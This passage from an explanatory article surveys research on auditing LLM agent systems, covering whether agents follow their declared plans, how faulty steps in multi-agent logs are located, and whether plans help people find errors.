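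Firmer instructions were a weak substitute for the tool. The strongest instruction was to treat the structure as "the ultimate truth," even when it contradicted common sense. On average, it raised $F_{\text{Strong}}$ by about three points for grading and six for checking claims. The effect varied widely between models. For checking claims, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 50% to 76%, while Qwen3-235B's fell from 10% to 1%.

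Training models to prefer answers that followed the edits worked better in some cases. Qwen3-8B rose from 52% to 73% on grading. But on checking claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% while $F_{\text{Strong}}$ fell from 31% to 29%, so it became much better at the task but no more likely to follow an edit.

The researchers tested only open models, because outsiders don't have enough control over the replies of most closed ones. They also switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. And they chose tasks in which the structure fully determines the answer, whereas no code can compute the paragraph that the shop's plan implies. The developer could still try a rough version of the test by moving the coffee machine complaint to another section of the plan, rerunning the drafting steps, and checking whether the text moves with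 it.

### Do agents carry out the plans they write?

Editing a plan shows whether the output depends on it, but an auditor also needs to know whether the system did what the plan listed. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compares three setups. In the first, the agent had no plan and chose each action after seeing the result of the last. In the second, the agent wrote a plan and then worked in the same way, with the plan in its prompt. In the third, the model chose a type of plan, and software enforced it by controlling which part ran next.

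A plan could be a fixed list, a list the agent revised after each step, a hierarchy of subgoals for separate workers, or a search that tried several plans and kept the best result. The researchers tested three models on simulated household tasks (ALFWorld), software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) and two sets of website tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena).

Software checked whether the agent that had the plan only in its prompt had carried out every step in the stated order, with extra actions allowed in between. The paper's abstract reports 22% to 45% for three of the benchmarks, but the full results range from 12.1% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V4 on WebArena.

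| Benchmark | All plans | Under 4 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps | Over 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22–27% | 53–92% | 37–50% | 5–21% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Mind2Web | 28–45% | 62–73% | 25–39% | 13–31% | 9–13% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 12–25% | 33–48% | 13–26% | 4–16% | 6–21% | 0–4% |
| WebArena | 42–68% | 66–85% | 59–69% | 40–64% | 18–52% | 5–33% |

*Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the three models. Some of the groups contain few runs.*

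Longer plans were much less likely to be followed in full, but length may not be the only reason. On ALFWorld, Gemma's hierarchical plans averaged 10 steps and its revisable lists averaged 4.3, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of plan type. A search plan can also list alternatives, such as looking for a tomato in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds the tomato in the fridge has no reason to try the countertop, but it would fail a check that requires every step.

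It isn't always obvious whether an agent followed its plan. Two people independently judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and agreed on 71. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.35, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The software agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. Two auditors reading the same plan and log could therefore reach different conclusions, and the percentages in the table are less precise than they look.

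### What enforcing the plan changed

On ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues report, enforcement nearly doubled DeepSeek-V4's success rate, from 48% to 92%. The gain on SWE-bench Verified was smaller, from 36% to 44%. These figures come from applying the best type of plan on each benchmark to every task. Enforcement helped less when the model chose the type itself:

| Benchmark | Plan only in the prompt | Enforced, model chooses the type | Enforced, best single type |
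|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 48% | 72% | 92% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 36% | 42% | 44% |
| WebArena | 47% | 46% | 58% |
| Mind2Web | 4% | 5% | 6% |

*Results for DeepSeek-V4.*

Search did best on ALFWorld, but it tried about three plans per task. The extra attempts explain only part of its success, because an agent without a plan reached 53% when it made three attempts and the same kind of judge picked one. Hierarchical plans reached 84% without several full attempts. So enforcement seems to have helped on this benchmark, but search's 92% overstates what a developer would gain just by making an agent stick to the plan it chose.

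Even an enforced plan can be a poor record of what happened. The software guaranteed the order of the steps, but an agent could run out of its allotted actions before it finished. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4's hierarchical plans averaged 13.7 steps, and the agent completed about two of them. It completed the whole plan in only 0.5% of tasks, yet this type of plan solved more tasks than any other. An auditor who read the plan as a history would think the agent had done much more work than it had. The system therefore has to record which steps ran and what they returned.

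A good-looking plan was also a weak sign of success. On ALFWorld, a model rated each plan using the goal, the available tools and the plan itself. The correlation between its ratings and task success was never above 0.18.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

When an output is wrong, the auditor has to find where the error began. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this task, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

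Three experts spent 84 hours in total labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes for each one, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Models did badly, correctly naming the responsible agent at best 53.5% of the time and the exact step at best 14.2% of the time. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method tested was also much better at finding the agent than the step.

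Diagnosis is difficult partly because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 21% of the cases can't be reliably diagnosed from such logs. The researchers collected 220 new failures with complete records, including prompts, tool results and each system's setup. A model searching the full record found the faulty step 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. Letting it rerun parts of the system to test its hypotheses raised this to 33%.

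The kitchen shop would have the same problem if it saved only the text each step produced. If a section leaves out the coffee machine, the drafting step may have omitted the complaint, or the complaint may never have reached that step. The accountant can tell which happened only if the record includes the prompt given to that step.

Researchers don't always agree on which step to blame. Suppose the shop's grouping step miscounts the leaks and a later validation step misses the error. Under the Who&When definition, the grouping step is to blame because it made the earliest mistake that mattered. Chen and colleagues would blame the validation step, since its job was to catch such errors and the report could still have been corrected at that point. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), other researchers argue that labeling a single step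 as the cause often makes little sense.

Results on Who&When have improved considerably since 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then trace suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one case, one agent retrieved a table of top films, and another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when comparing the table with a second ranking, so the final count was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the comparison as the error. Across three recent models, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 48.9% to 52.7% of cases.

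When the same models were simply given the whole log and asked for the faulty step, they identified it correctly only 14.7% to 17.9% of the time. But their answers were within three steps of the faulty one in 61% to 73% of cases, compared with 69% to 72% for DeFA. A developer willing to read a few neighboring steps may not gain much from the more elaborate method.

DeFA scored even higher, at 76.3% to 80.3%, on 300 artificial failures from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. As *ReCast* (2026) describes, the benchmark's creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result if the run then failed. The faulty step is therefore known for certain, but it may also be easy to spot. The simple method found about 70% of the faulty steps on this set, compared with at most 18% on Who&When.

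Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that some of the inserted errors are easy to detect. They trained a basic text classifier to score the reasoning in each step without access to the rest of the run. It picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the benchmark's systems. In one of these systems, the agent's reasoning also stopped after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time.

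Models trained on that system's labels scored almost perfectly but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points. DeFA uses untrained models, so it probably doesn't depend much on this clue, but the Who&When results are a better guide to how well DeFA would do on real failures.

An explicit plan might make such tracing easier because each step specifies which earlier results it uses, whereas DeFA's model has to infer these connections from the log. But the specified connections would help only if the system had followed the plan, and none of these studies compares failures with and without an explicit plan.

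### Do plans help people find mistakes?

No published test seems to have had human auditors investigate the same failures with and without an explicit plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people revised faulty plans for several agents to get the right answer. That is closer to reviewing a plan before a run than to working out afterwards what went wrong.

Other experiments have tested whether the layout of a model's reasoning helps people check it. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 people look for errors in solutions to school math problems. The detection rate was 73.5% with ordinary text and 85.6% with an interactive graph that connected each result to the values it came from. People using the graph were also slightly faster, averaging 57.9 seconds per problem compared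 with 64.7 for text.

The graph can't account for all of the improvement, because an interactive version of the text, with colored numbers, a summary and buttons for moving through the steps, reached 80.6%. Most of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so the experiment also provides little evidence about how often people would object to correct work.

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) came closer to testing plans. The researchers showed 50 people solutions from GPT-5 in six formats, including one that stated a plan before carrying it out and one that broke the problem into smaller questions. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and questions that combine several facts, and the solutions averaged about four steps. For the error-finding task, they put one mistake into each of 42 solutions.

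Participants preferred the formats with plans and smaller questions, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they also flagged correct solutions as wrong more often, and they often trusted these formats highly while being less willing to check them. The solutions were much shorter than the log of a working chain, and a plan might be more useful for finding the right place to look in a longer log. Still, the shop's accountant might like having a plan and check the report less carefully because of it.
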